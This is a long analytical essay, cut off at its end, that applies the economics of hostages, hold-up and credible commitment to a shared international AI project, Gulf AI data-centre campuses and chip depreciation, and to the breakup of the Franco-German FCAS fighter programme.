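A government that promises to buy out its partner may later refuse to pay, and often no court can force it to. The promise is more believable if the government first puts up something it would lose by refusing. Economists call such an asset a *hostage*, after the relatives whom rulers once handed over to guarantee a treaty.

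### Promises that need a guarantee

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why the power to bind oneself is useful. A company's legal "right to be sued" helps it borrow, because few people would lend to a company they could not sue. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both want a promise of silence that the prisoner will keep once he is free. The prisoner could make such a promise credible by confessing to something that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, by doing something of the kind in front of the kidnapper.

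Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, brought this reasoning into the study of business contracts. He argues that companies often support a deal with specialised investments they cannot reverse. In an example he takes from the economist Benjamin Klein, a franchise company makes its franchisees rent their premises from it on short leases. A franchisee that lets quality slip can then lose the lease and whatever it has spent on the site.

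### How large must a hostage be?

According to *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009), a hostage must be worth more to its giver than the giver would gain by defecting. Suppose a partner could gain 30 by taking the joint work and leaving, but would forfeit a hostage it values at 40. Defecting would leave it 10 worse off, so it stays. If its growing capability raises the gain to 60, defecting would leave it 20 better off, and the same hostage no longer binds it.

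The giver must also expect to lose the hostage if it defects. If it sees only a 70% chance of losing a hostage worth 40, its expected loss is 28, and a gain of 30 is enough to make it defect. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, describes a medieval case in which a hostage failed. King Stephen of England agreed to let John Marshal surrender later, on condition that John gave his second son as a hostage. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son, and the "hammer and anvil" to make more. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued the boy, and was not hard-hearted enough to carry out the threat.

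An honest partner can also lose its hostage, perhaps after an accident that looks like a breach, so Raub's model has an upper limit on the hostage as well as a lower one. Suppose that cooperation is worth 10 to the giver, and that an honest giver has a one-in-ten chance of losing the hostage. With a hostage of 100, its expected loss from cooperating honestly is 10, so it would refuse to give anything larger. Defecting would raise the expected loss by 90, to 100, so the hostage offsets a gain from defecting of at most 90. If the partner's growing capability raises the gain above 90, any hostage large enough to bind it would be too large for it to accept.

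So the value of a hostage has to grow with the temptation to break the agreement, or the partners have to find another safeguard. Schelling suggests reducing the temptation. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use might have to make it militarily useless.

Partners can also divide the deal into small steps. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each might cheat after the other has paid, but if they take turns making small gifts, neither risks more than one small gift. In the example, six steps might turn a single gain of 60 from cheating into a gain of 10 at each step. The original hostage of 40 would then be enough to deter cheating even at the last step, when the partners have no future cooperation to lose.

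### Why a hostage should be worth little to its holder

A partner that holds a valuable hostage may look for an excuse to keep it. Suppose the holder expects to earn 15 from the rest of the partnership. If the hostage is 40 in cash, the holder gains 25 by inventing a breach and keeping the money. If the hostage is an asset worth 40 to the giver but only 2 to the holder, the holder loses 13 by doing the same. The giver stands to lose 40 in both cases, so it has equally good reason to behave.

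Parisi (2017) distinguishes a hostage, which the giver values more than the holder does, from collateral, which both sides generally value equally. Williamson illustrates this with a king who loves his two daughters equally and does better to hand over the ugly one. Parisi adds that such a hostage may have no market price, so the holder cannot easily tell how much the giver would mind losing it, a problem Stephen had with John Marshal's son.

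A hostage that is worthless to its holder has a cost, however, because the holder gets no compensation if the deal falls through. A model in Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) helps to show how much this matters. Suppose that a supplier has to spend 10 on a specialised machine before the buyer knows how much it will want the product. The product may turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Making it costs another 20, and the supplier sets a price at which it expects to break even. With these invented figures, Williamson's formulas give the following results:

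| What the buyer loses if it cancels | Price | Lowest value at which the buyer accepts delivery | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 | 35.5 | 20.8 |
| 10 in cash, which goes to the supplier | 30.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 |
| An asset worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to the supplier | 33.0 | 23.0 | 19.7 |

A cash hostage works best here. The supplier can charge less because it receives 10 when the buyer cancels, and the buyer accepts the product whenever it is worth more than the 20 it costs to make. The hostage that is worthless to the supplier leaves the buyer worse off than no hostage at all because, although it makes the buyer less likely to cancel, nobody receives what the buyer loses by canceling.

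These results assume that the supplier is honest. Williamson warns that a supplier might falsely claim to have bought a machine, then use a technicality to keep the cash. An unattractive hostage protects the buyer from this. It also works well if the supplier only wants to identify reliable buyers, since unreliable buyers will be less willing to offer one.

Raub reports that compensation strongly affected trust and cooperation in laboratory experiments. The best hostage therefore depends on whether honest failures or a dishonest holder is the greater risk to the partners.

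### Matching investments

Each partner can make a *relationship-specific investment*, meaning one that is worth much less outside the partnership, and keep it on its own premises. Both then lose if the partnership ends, and neither has handed over anything the other could seize.

Williamson shows how this can also keep trade going in a bad month. Suppose two companies each make a part that the other needs. A part costs 10 to make and sells for 20, but this month it is worth only 19 to each buyer. A company that considered only its purchase would refuse delivery to save 1, although the part is worth 9 more than it costs to make. If refusing also ends its own sales to the other company, it loses a profit of 10, so it accepts delivery. If the part is worth nothing this month, accepting would lose 20 on the purchase to keep a profit of only 10, so both companies sensibly stop trading.

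Williamson says that this defence of reciprocal trade applies only if both sides have put specialised assets at risk. Regulators have been suspicious of reciprocal trade between competitors. In a 1973 case against the largest American oil companies, the US Federal Trade Commission argued that their exchanges of petroleum helped keep them dependent on one another, which limited competition.

A matching investment can also stop binding a partner as that partner grows stronger. A company whose factory would be worth 40 less without its partner has 40 to lose by leaving, but it may have only 10 to lose once it finds another customer. A partner's growing capability can raise its gain from defecting while reducing the value of its hostage.

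Schelling mentions that competitors may exchange shares as well. A company that owns 10% of its partner bears 10% of the partner's loss from a break. If the company would gain 30 from a break and the partner would lose 100, the company would need a stake of more than 30% for its share of the loss to outweigh its gain, and it would have to be unable to sell the shares first. By this reasoning, Volkswagen's 4.99% stake in XPeng does little by itself to keep the two together.

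There is some evidence that ties of this kind make partnerships last longer. In Kogut's study of 92 ventures, partners with other business agreements were less likely to dissolve the venture. In *Chief Executive*, Kogut compares their position to nuclear deterrence, because ending the venture would also put the other agreements at risk. He also found that rivalry between the partners could offset this effect.

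Companies that work well together probably sign more agreements, so the finding may partly reflect good relationships rather than the effect of the agreements themselves. The result also concerns dissolutions, not buyouts, so other agreements may stop a partner from walking out but not stop the stronger partner from taking over.

*Determinants of duration in marketing versus manufacturing international joint ventures*, a dissertation covering 1985 to 1995, found that ventures were more stable when the partners held equal shares. This could be because matching stakes bind both sides, or because equal shares also give the partners equal votes.

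Mutual dependence has not always kept governments from breaking with each other. Russia and its European customers had both invested heavily in gas pipelines, yet Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022, after invading Ukraine. American aid did not stop Sri Lanka from nationalising foreign companies' petrol distribution in the 1960s. A hostage that would bind a company may not bind a government that cares more about territory or independence than about money.

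### What could serve as a hostage in a shared AI project?

Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" includes several measures that would work somewhat like hostages, though applying Williamson's theory to them is an inference. The plan would make chip-supplying countries founding members, spread data centres over several countries, let the founders shut them down, and require several founders' consent to use the model weights, mainly to guard against an American takeover.

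The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could respond to a takeover by withholding chips or the machines that make them. In effect, the United States would have put its future supply at risk. The suppliers would lose sales by withholding them, so they have a reason to be cautious. But they could also threaten a government that had kept its word in order to get better terms, which would be another form of hold-up.

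This hostage's value depends on how quickly the United States could manage without foreign suppliers. Suppose a takeover is worth 60 to the United States, and it loses 20 for each year without their equipment. If it needs four years to replace them, it would lose 80, so it has no reason to take over. If AI helps its engineers do the job in two years, it would lose only 40, and a takeover would be worthwhile. Stockpiling chips would also weaken the threat. And if the chips it already has are enough to build the AI that matters most, withholding later deliveries would come too late.

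The suppliers could put something at risk too. Forethought suggests they might expand production for the project and sell their most advanced chips only to it. Their factories would then depend on one customer, which would give them a reason to keep the project together. Taiwan would not be a founding member, because Forethought hopes leaving it out would make China more willing to join, so the founders would not control TSMC's chips.

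Unlike Williamson's ugly princess, a data centre on another member's territory is something the host would very much like to have. The host would be less tempted to seize it if the machines could run only with software or weights that other members controlled.

Spreading out the data centres may also bind the United States less than it seems. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and host half of the data centres. If it kept its half and lost the rest, it would still have roughly as much hardware as it had paid for. Losing access to the other half of the project's compute could be serious while more compute still led to better AI, though the chips lose value with age.

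A shared power to shut down the data centres is closer to the ideal hostage, since the members who use it gain nothing they can keep. They could still threaten a shutdown to win concessions, and an error or a cyberattack could cause one. Forethought proposes nine founding members. If each could act alone and had a 2% chance a year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be about 17%. If a shutdown required two members, the chance of two or more acting wrongly in the same year would be about 1%, assuming their errors were independent.

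The members might also be reluctant to use this power, as Stephen was. If their own hospitals and power grids came to rely on the project's AI, a complete shutdown would hurt them too, and the United States might doubt that they would order one. Schelling argues that a series of small threats is often more believable than one enormous one. The members might therefore switch off a tenth of the compute after a first breach and more after a second. But they could do little if the United States had already copied the weights to a data centre they could not switch off.

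Dividing the weights could help to prevent this. Forethought proposes encrypting them, if this proves technically feasible, and giving each founding member a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, six would have to agree. One part is useless alone, so no member could gain by leaving with its own. But any four founders could block the model's use and demand something in return for their agreement, and six could unlock it without the United States.

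This device works more by reducing the gain from defection, much like making the island useless, than by threatening a loss. A government that seized the data centres but could not decrypt the weights would have the chips without the model. If this lowered its gain from 60 to 20, a hostage of 40 would bind it again.

However, a computer generally needs the decrypted weights to run a model, so whoever controls the machines might be able to copy the weights while the model is running. Dividing the weights also protects only existing models. A member that has learned to train a better model doesn't need the old weights, so the partners would need to protect each new model before anyone had a complete copy.

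Access to AI can be a hostage as well. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on American strategy, suggests that the United States could let other countries use its advanced models through a service that it can cut off. The risk of losing access gives those countries a reason to keep their promises, but it does little to bind the United States. The post also suggests putting valuable resources in escrow, so that a country loses them if it breaks the agreement. That could bind the United States too, if it did not control the third party holding the resources.

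Another of the post's suggestions resembles Schelling's small steps. If China agreed to stop some of its advanced AI work, it could first pause its programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke its word.

The post warns that such methods may stop working late in AI development because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Small steps also work less well if AI improves in large jumps. If one new model could raise the leader's gain from 30 to 60, the partners would need to get a larger hostage from the leader before the model was finished, while the leader still needed them enough to agree.

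## Does fast-ageing AI hardware protect a project from being seized or squeezed?

One optimistic argument about AI is that a partner that needs new equipment from the others every year always has something to lose, even if it has given no hostage. A copper mine can go on producing for decades after a government seizes it if local engineers can run it, but a data centre needs a steady supply of new chips, software and engineers to keep up with its rivals. A government that seized a data centre would soon be left with outdated equipment, so it might do better to leave the owner alone and wait for the next delivery.

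The argument draws on research about hold-up and expropriation outside AI, so applying it to a shared AI project is an inference.

### Investment that never finishes

In the simplest models of hold-up, an investor builds once and then bargains. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (Che and Sákovics, 2004), both sides can keep investing until they agree on terms. If they are patient enough, hold-up need not make them invest too little, although other inefficiencies may remain.

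*A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) shows how this can work even where no court would help. In the model, a seller invests and the buyer can take the whole benefit without paying. If the seller had to invest everything at once, the buyer would pay nothing, so the seller would not invest. The seller therefore invests in instalments, and the buyer repays each one because the seller would otherwise stop.

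In the paper's numerical example, the ideal total investment is 1, and after each instalment there is a 10% chance that outside events end the relationship. The formulas give a first instalment of 0.20 and then four of about 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. The first brings about 70% of the possible gain, and the first five together bring 91%.

The instalments have to shrink because the buyer pays only to secure the investment still to come, and less of it remains each time. There also cannot be a known last instalment. The buyer would have no reason to pay for it, so the investor would not make it, and the same reasoning would then rule out each earlier instalment. A known last year ruins the deal in Thomas and Worrall's model in the same way.

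Fast-ageing hardware could reduce the risk of a project being seized or squeezed. Unlike a railway, a frontier data centre is never finished, because its chips lose value while the project is still buying more. The investment still to come need not shrink. But a very large delivery could tempt the buyer to keep it and forgo the rest, and the arrangement could break down if everyone expected a particular generation of chips to be the last that mattered.

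Opp (2012) argues in *Expropriation risk and technology* that a firm's lead in technology protects its investment as a kind of property right, because a government that seized the project would run it less well. In a 2008 version of the paper, Opp shows that a firm will not invest at all if the government could earn too large a fraction of the project's best possible profit by itself. The limit is about 51% with the values used for one of the paper's graphs, which include a discount factor of 0.75 for the government. It rises to about 78% if the government is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9.

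As the government in this model becomes more skilled, it can at first demand a larger share. But above a certain level of skill, seizure becomes so tempting that the firm has to invest less, and the government's income falls.

Opp reports that Bolivia had to abandon its announced expropriation of the gas industry in 2006 because it lacked local expertise. Kobrin's counts also fit the theory, since governments seized mines and utilities more often than factories and trading companies. But resentment of foreign control could also explain that pattern, as the revolutionary governments Kennedy discusses suggest.

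The gap in Opp's model stays the same from year to year, but with AI chips, the gap between the seized equipment and the newest would keep widening, even if the host's engineers were as good as the owner's.

### Adding age to the host's choice

The earlier condition for keeping a deal assumed that a seized project would produce the same amount every year. Suppose instead that the host can run it at full output in the first year, but that output then falls by a fraction *a* each year. With *d* again as the discount factor, seizing the project is worth

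1 + d(1 − a) + d²(1 − a)² + … = 1 / (1 − d(1 − a)).

A host that keeps the deal receives a share *s* of a constant output, worth s / (1 − d). It therefore keeps the deal only if

s ≥ (1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − a)).

| Output lost each year after a seizure (a) | Share the host needs if d = 0.9 | Share the host needs if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
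| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Fast ageing can protect an owner a great deal. A patient host wants 69% of the output if the equipment depreciates by 5% a year, but only 27% if it depreciates by 30%.

Most of this protection disappears if the members expect the next few years to decide everything. With *d* = 0.5, each year counts half as much as the one before, so the first three years contain 88% of the value the host expects from the project. A host that seizes the chips may be able to use them long enough to capture most of that value. The 27% then becomes 77%, which few owners could afford to pay. This result is awkward for shared AI projects, which many people want precisely because they think the decisive years are close.

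A government might also become impatient because it fears losing an election or a war. In Opp's model, a sudden rise in impatience can set off seizures, starting with the industries that are technically easiest to run.

The formula assumes that the owner keeps renewing the equipment and that the host can buy no new chips after a seizure and faces no other penalty. If the host could buy even second-rate chips elsewhere, it would want more than the table shows. If it could run the seized machines only half as well as the owner after the first year, the 27% would fall to about 19%. The formula also treats renewal as continuous, but chips arrive in batches, and the host would be most tempted to seize the equipment just after a large delivery.

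Fast ageing is expensive for the owner, too. Suppose a full set of equipment costs as much as two years of output, and investors want a 10% annual return on that money. If the equipment loses 5% of its value a year, the owner needs 0.10 of each year's output for replacements and 0.20 for the investors. That leaves 0.70, just enough for a host that wants 0.69. If the equipment loses 30% a year, replacements take 0.60 and only 0.20 is left. The deal fails because the host wants 0.27, even though that is much less than before. If the equipment still lost 30% a year but cost one and a half years of output, 0.40 would be left, well above what the host wants, and the deal would work.

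### How fast do AI chips lose value?

Companies have to estimate how long their servers will last because they spread the cost over those years in their accounts. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) explains that the large cloud companies used to assume three or four years and now mostly assume five or six.

Amazon and Meta revised their estimates of equipment life in opposite directions in 2025. Amazon cut the life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing in particular the faster pace of AI development. This added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta extended the life of most of its equipment to five and a half years, which Hudson Labs estimated would reduce its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life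 From 4 to 6 Years* reports that Microsoft gave a range of two to six years for its 2026 financial year.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing crash, thinks that depreciating the chips over two to three years is more realistic. He estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, replied that its customers use a period of four to six years because they have seen the chips last that long. Fortune (2026) reports another estimate, of about three years, based on how much profit Nvidia's H100 chips earn as they age.

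Cooper is not persuaded that the companies' figures are unreasonable. In accounting, an asset's useful life is how long its owner expects to use it, so two companies with different replacement plans can both be right. An owner that assumes too long a life will also have to report a loss later. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

SiliconANGLE (2025) rejects a useful life of two to three years because chips bought for training can later do the less demanding work of running finished models, though it expects companies to shorten their estimates from six years to five. Even chip buyers are unsure how long the chips will last. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that the company's place at the frontier depended on whether the best chips last three years, four, five or longer, according to *The big wrinkle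 in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025).

Part of this dispute is about what "value" means. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes four measures: what a chip cost, less depreciation; what it earns for its owner; what a buyer would pay for it; and what the same computing power would cost today. A chip can be obsolete by the last measure and still run perfectly well. High rental prices for old chips show that they are still useful, but the market for used AI chips is thin, and shortages and gluts make prices swing.

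A host government's incentive to seize chips depends on how valuable they would be for its intended use. A government that wants to run AI models for its hospitals might be content with six-year-old chips, but one that wants to train frontier models might find the same chips inadequate after two years.

Suppose that seized chips keep their full output for *L* years and are then worthless. The host's condition then requires a share of at least 1 − dᴸ. For a patient host, with *d* = 0.9, that is 0.27 if the chips last three years, 0.41 if they last five and 0.47 if they last six, so the accounting dispute over lifetimes matters. For an impatient host, with *d* = 0.5, the shares are 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98, so it would be tempted to seize the chips under any of the three lifetimes.

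### What the host would still have

A data centre also contains things that age slowly. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft is extending the estimated life of its data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25. Grid connections and power stations can serve several generations of chips. Suppose that half of a project's output depends on chips that lose 30% a year and half on buildings and power that lose 5%. With *d* = 0.9, a host then needs 48% of the output instead of 27%.

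This assumes that the host can fill the building with someone else's chips. Rajgopal points out that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling, so a building can become obsolete long before it wears out.

Trained model weights do not wear out, although they lose value as rivals release better models. A host that copied them could run them on any suitable chips, including chips bought elsewhere. If a particular model gave its holder a lasting advantage, later models might come too late to matter, and the weights would hold their value more like the mine than the chips.

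Know-how also outlasts the chips. Local engineers who have run a large cluster for several years could run the next one, so the host could produce more without its partner. Fast-ageing chips don't slow this learning and may even speed it up, because each replacement gives the engineers more practice.

### The Gulf campuses

The Gulf states are a useful test case because they are building large data centres around American chips. According to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), Stargate UAE is a joint venture between OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, the holding company for most of Abu Dhabi's AI businesses. Its cluster is one gigawatt, and Soliman's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) describes a plan to expand the campus to five gigawatts. In Saudi Arabia, the sovereign wealth fund is paying for data centres run by Humain, the national AI company.

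The American government controls the supply of chips through export licences. In November 2025 it allowed Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s and cleared tens of thousands for G42. Under a separate agreement with Nvidia, Humain may buy up to 600,000 of the company's processors over three years, some of them for data centres in the United States. Staggered deliveries like these resemble Pitchford and Snyder's instalments, since a host that mistreated its partners would risk losing the remaining chips.

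The hosts made concessions before most of the chips arrived. After talks with American officials, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese technology companies and removed Huawei chips from its data centres. The break was only partial, because G42's stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, went to another state-owned company.

Marks, in *The Landlord Question*, expects the hosts' bargaining power to grow. He compares Saudi Arabia to a landlord that provides the site and electricity and sets the lease terms. Its tenants install their own chips and run their own models for their own customers. Once a tenant's data and customers depend on the site, moving is expensive, so the landlord can ask for more. This resembles Vernon's account of the mine.

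The tenant may be less trapped than this suggests. Marks himself notes that the work of running models for businesses moves easily to wherever it is cheapest, and that American laboratories have committed most of their training compute elsewhere through 2027. A tenant whose chips are five years old also has to buy new ones, and it can put them in another country. The host's leverage may therefore grow between deliveries and fall each time the tenant decides where to put its next chips.

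A host can squeeze a project without seizing anything, for example by charging more for electricity. Marks gives a Saudi price for cloud-computing companies of 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, against an American industrial average of about 9 cents. A campus using one gigawatt all year would pay about $420 million at the Saudi price and $790 million at the American one, so the host could add up to $370 million a year before its power cost more than American power. The host might also raise the price because it could not keep up the subsidy, rather than to exploit the project. Marks cites a Saudi research centre's estimate that AI data centres could use up to 11.6% of the country's electricity by 2030, and subsidies on that scale would be hard to sustain.

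There is also no settled law on who owns or controls the weights of a model that an American laboratory trains in a Saudi data centre, or on whether Riyadh could block an American demand for information about the model. Marks thinks this uncertainty is one reason the Gulf has signed far more business for running models than for training them.

No Gulf government appears to have tried to seize one of these campuses. This fits the theory, but the campuses are new, and the hosts have other reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Gulf state funds have invested in American AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and a seizure could put that money at risk.

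The worst damage so far came from outside the partnerships. Soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* reports that the strikes knocked out banking, transport and food-delivery apps, and that the UAE site was still down two and a half months later. These were cloud data centres, but the new AI campuses face the same danger.

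The threat to withhold new chips could not have deterred Iran, which was not expecting any. Fast ageing also makes a long closure more harmful to the owner. Even if every chip survives, a data centre closed for two and a half months loses about 7% of its equipment's three-year life, while a mine closed for the same time loses less than 1% of its equipment's 25-year life.

Investors mostly stayed. EnterpriseAM puts the planned data centres at $46.1 billion in the UAE and $35.3 billion in Saudi Arabia, and reports that both programmes are continuing. A shared AI project could limit such losses by spreading its data centres across several countries, which would also leave each host with less to seize.

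### The supplier can squeeze the host

Dependence on new chips protects the tenant from the host, but it makes the host vulnerable to whoever controls the chips. The host has paid for land, buildings and power stations that may last for decades but are worth much less without modern hardware. It is now the party with the sunk investment, and the supplier can threaten to leave. Chip suppliers could use the same power against the United States under the last section's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI".

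Suppose a campus earns its host 25 a year with the newest American chips and 10 with the best alternative. Once the host has built the campus, the supplier can demand up to 15 a year, in money or political concessions, before the host would do better to switch. For example, Marks describes how, if Humain rented computing power to Chinese companies, Washington might later require it to drop them as a condition of getting more American hardware.

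The host's best defence is another supplier. If better Chinese chips raised its alternative income from 10 to 20, the American side could demand only 5. Soliman judged in December 2025 that only the United States could supply data centres on this scale in the region, but that China might catch up within a few years. G42 gave up some of this protection when it removed its Huawei chips to become a more trustworthy customer for the Americans. Humain has also said it will not build on Chinese technology.

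The supplier also has something to lose. Soliman argues that the United States needs the Gulf's energy and capital to expand its own computing capacity, so a supplier that demanded too much could lose future sites. Che and Sákovics find in *Contractual Remedies to the Holdup Problem* that when partners keep investing, it can be best for different partners to own assets that work only together. In a shared AI project, one member might own the power supply and another the chips, so that either could stop the project but neither could run it alone.

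The supplier could reassure the host by promising several generations of chips in advance. But if the host believed those chips would arrive whatever it did, it would have less reason to refrain from seizing the campus or squeezing the project.

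## Why do countries leave joint fighter aircraft programmes?

Governments have built fighter aircraft together for more than half a century. Like a shared AI project, these programmes cost tens of billions, take years to produce anything usable, and depend on know-how that each country guards closely. The main partners are also states, whereas most research on joint ventures covers companies. Any lesson for AI is still an inference, because a fighter is harder to copy than model weights.

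### How partners share the costs and the work

Suppose a fighter costs €20 billion to develop and two countries want 200 aircraft each. A country that develops it alone spends €100 million per aircraft on development. If the two share one design at the same total cost, the development cost per aircraft falls to €50 million.

In practice, the total cost rises because partners duplicate work and spend time negotiating. The Eurofighter, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together, has a final assembly line in each country. A rule of thumb associated with the British defence economist Keith Hartley is that development costs rise with the square root of the number of partners. For the €20 billion fighter, it gives these figures:

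| Partners | Total development cost | Each partner's equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20.0 billion | €20.0 billion |
| 2 | €28.3 billion | €14.1 billion |
| 3 | €34.6 billion | €11.5 billion |
| 4 | €40.0 billion | €10.0 billion |

Under this rough rule, a programme with four partners costs twice as much in total as a programme run by one country, but each partner pays half of what it would have paid alone. A government might therefore join a programme that it expects to be inefficient.

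This saving depends on the partners wanting much the same aircraft. *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2013), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined American aircraft shared by several branches of the armed forces. According to Roll Call's summary, *Rand Evaluates Joint Fighter Programs* (2014), these programmes had not historically reduced the total cost of buying and running the aircraft. A major reason was the difficulty of fitting different requirements into one design. Lorell and colleagues advised the Pentagon to avoid such programmes unless the services had identical, stable requirements.

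The study covered the armed services of one country, so its results do not capture the benefit of sharing costs with other countries. But those services answer to the same defence secretary, who can settle their disagreements, while governments with different needs have no shared authority to do so.

Each government also wants *workshare*, the part of the design and production that goes to its own industry. The Eurofighter partners tied workshare to the number of aircraft each country planned to buy, which gives a government a reason to promise a large order, win the work and cut the order later. The American-led F-35 programme instead made companies from partner countries compete for most contracts, so governments that helped fund it had no guaranteed share of the work.

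Partners also have to choose a lead contractor, the company that makes the final design decisions and usually manages the suppliers. The lead contractor learns how to put a whole aircraft together, which a company that makes only the wings does not. Disputes over leadership are therefore partly about which partner will be able to build its next aircraft without the others.

### How the Future Combat Air System lost its fighter

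France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) on 13 July 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. It was to include a fighter, drones to fly with it and a secure network, called the "combat cloud", to link them. The programme was expected to cost about €100 billion, and the fighter was due to replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040.

Politicians decided on the SCAF partnership before anyone had worked out how it would function. In *Impasse du programme d'avion de combat du futur SCAF*, a question to the French government, Maurel recalls that the defence minister called it "above all a political project" in 2020. The French think tank IRIS, in *SCAF* (2026), traces the failure to the original agreement, which split responsibilities equally under French leadership. Dassault, the French company that builds the Rafale, had much more experience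 of designing fighters than Airbus, which represented Germany and later Spain. IRIS argues that Dassault should probably have had a larger share of the work on the fighter, but that this would have conflicted with the political agreement.

Spain's arrival made this harder. Dassault complained that it was supposed to lead but had one third of the work, while Airbus now had two thirds. According to *From Fighter to Cloud* (Tran, 2026), Dassault asked for 51% of the next phase, in which the partners were to build and fly a prototype by the end of the decade.

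The companies had already needed help from the top levels of government to agree on the previous phase in 2022. *FCAS*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the settlement covered workshare and access to each company's existing intellectual property. That phase was worth about €3.2 billion, or 3% of the programme's estimated cost.

In 2025, neither Airbus nor Dassault submitted the bid needed to begin the next phase. Airbus accepted Dassault as prime contractor but wanted what it called "interdependency". According to the POLITICO report *Berlin declares Franco-German fighter jet project dead in blow to Macron* (2026), Dassault wanted sole control over choosing suppliers, dividing the work and dealing with customers. That would have made Airbus a subcontractor with a limited view of the design. Airbus said this would turn a European programme into a French fighter that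 Germany and Spain helped to pay for.

The restricted view of the design mattered because German industry has not developed a fighter on its own since 1945. A learning race would explain both sides' behaviour. Working on the whole aircraft could give Airbus skills it lacked, and Dassault could protect its lead by keeping the most valuable parts to itself. RUSI notes that larger defence budgets had encouraged the German side to try to reproduce some of what Dassault contributed.

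The two countries also needed different aircraft. France wanted one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, which called for a lighter design. Germany needed neither ability and preferred a heavier aircraft for air combat. France's needs were no surprise, and the heads of the three countries' armed forces had signed a common statement of requirements by 2019. But as the workshare dispute continued, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly questioned whether his air force needed a new piloted fighter at all.

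Deadlines passed in December 2025 and February 2026. In March, Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, accused Airbus of breaking the original agreement, as Space War's *France's Dassault accuses Airbus of sabotaging European aircraft project* (2026) reports. The governments appointed one French and one German mediator, who also failed. Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gave up on the joint fighter on 5 June 2026, and German officials announced the decision three days later.

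It is unclear which side left the joint FCAS fighter programme. German officials said that Merz had advised Macron not to continue, and Airbus had lobbied against working with Dassault, but Dassault had refused an equal partnership for years. Großwald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years* argues that France "got the split Dassault always wanted". Dassault did gain the freedom to lead, but the French government lost two partners who would have shared the cost.

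### What survived, and where the partners went

The governments said the other parts of FCAS would continue. Airbus, the French company Thales and Spain's Indra were to keep developing the combat cloud, and a separate engine venture between French, German and Spanish companies was still working. In the Bundesregierung's *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026), France and Germany agreed to define a common standard so that their separate aircraft could exchange information, and set up a regular dialogue between their senior armaments officials.

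The split has nevertheless spread. Trappier told the French Senate on 1 July that a cloud was only "water vapour", according to Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture*. He also said Airbus had told Dassault to get out of the Eurodrone, a separate surveillance drone. The French government had cut its funding for it in April, which reduced Dassault's workshare. European Security's *Combat Cloud* reports that Germany restricted a €580 million tender for a combat cloud to German companies. If that is right, Thales may lead a joint network alongside a German one that does much the same job.

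France can keep the Rafale going with an upgrade due in 2032. Trappier says Dassault and its French suppliers have the skills to build the Rafale's successor, but not the money. He has put the cost of a new fighter at under €50 billion, and France has a public deficit of more than 5% of national income. A partner from outside Europe could help pay if it accepted French leadership.

Germany has more money but fewer skills. Airbus quickly formed Team Gen 6, a group of eight German and five Spanish companies, which Janes describes as an effort to continue work on the abandoned fighter. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has since said that German industry could not do it alone. In *Pistorius* (2026), he names two options, which are joining the British-Italian-Japanese Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) or starting a new project between Airbus and other European partners. He expects a decision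 by the end of March 2027.

In October, a leaked ministry document recommended working with Sweden and Spain. Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, points out that someone may have leaked it to improve Germany's bargaining position with the GCAP countries. Sweden has an experienced fighter manufacturer, Saab, but has made no firm commitment. The new aircraft would not be ready before the early 2040s, while GCAP aims for 2035.

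The British prime minister invited Germany to take part in GCAP on 8 October. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister opposed making Germany an equal partner and preferred to offer it observer status. An observer would have no role in designing the aircraft (Linnemann, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, 2026). The Italian government denied the report and called observer status a first step to full membership.

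Spain had mostly supported Germany in the dispute but was disappointed by the outcome. It would probably take part in a new European project, so its next aircraft depends largely on Germany's decision.

### France had left once before

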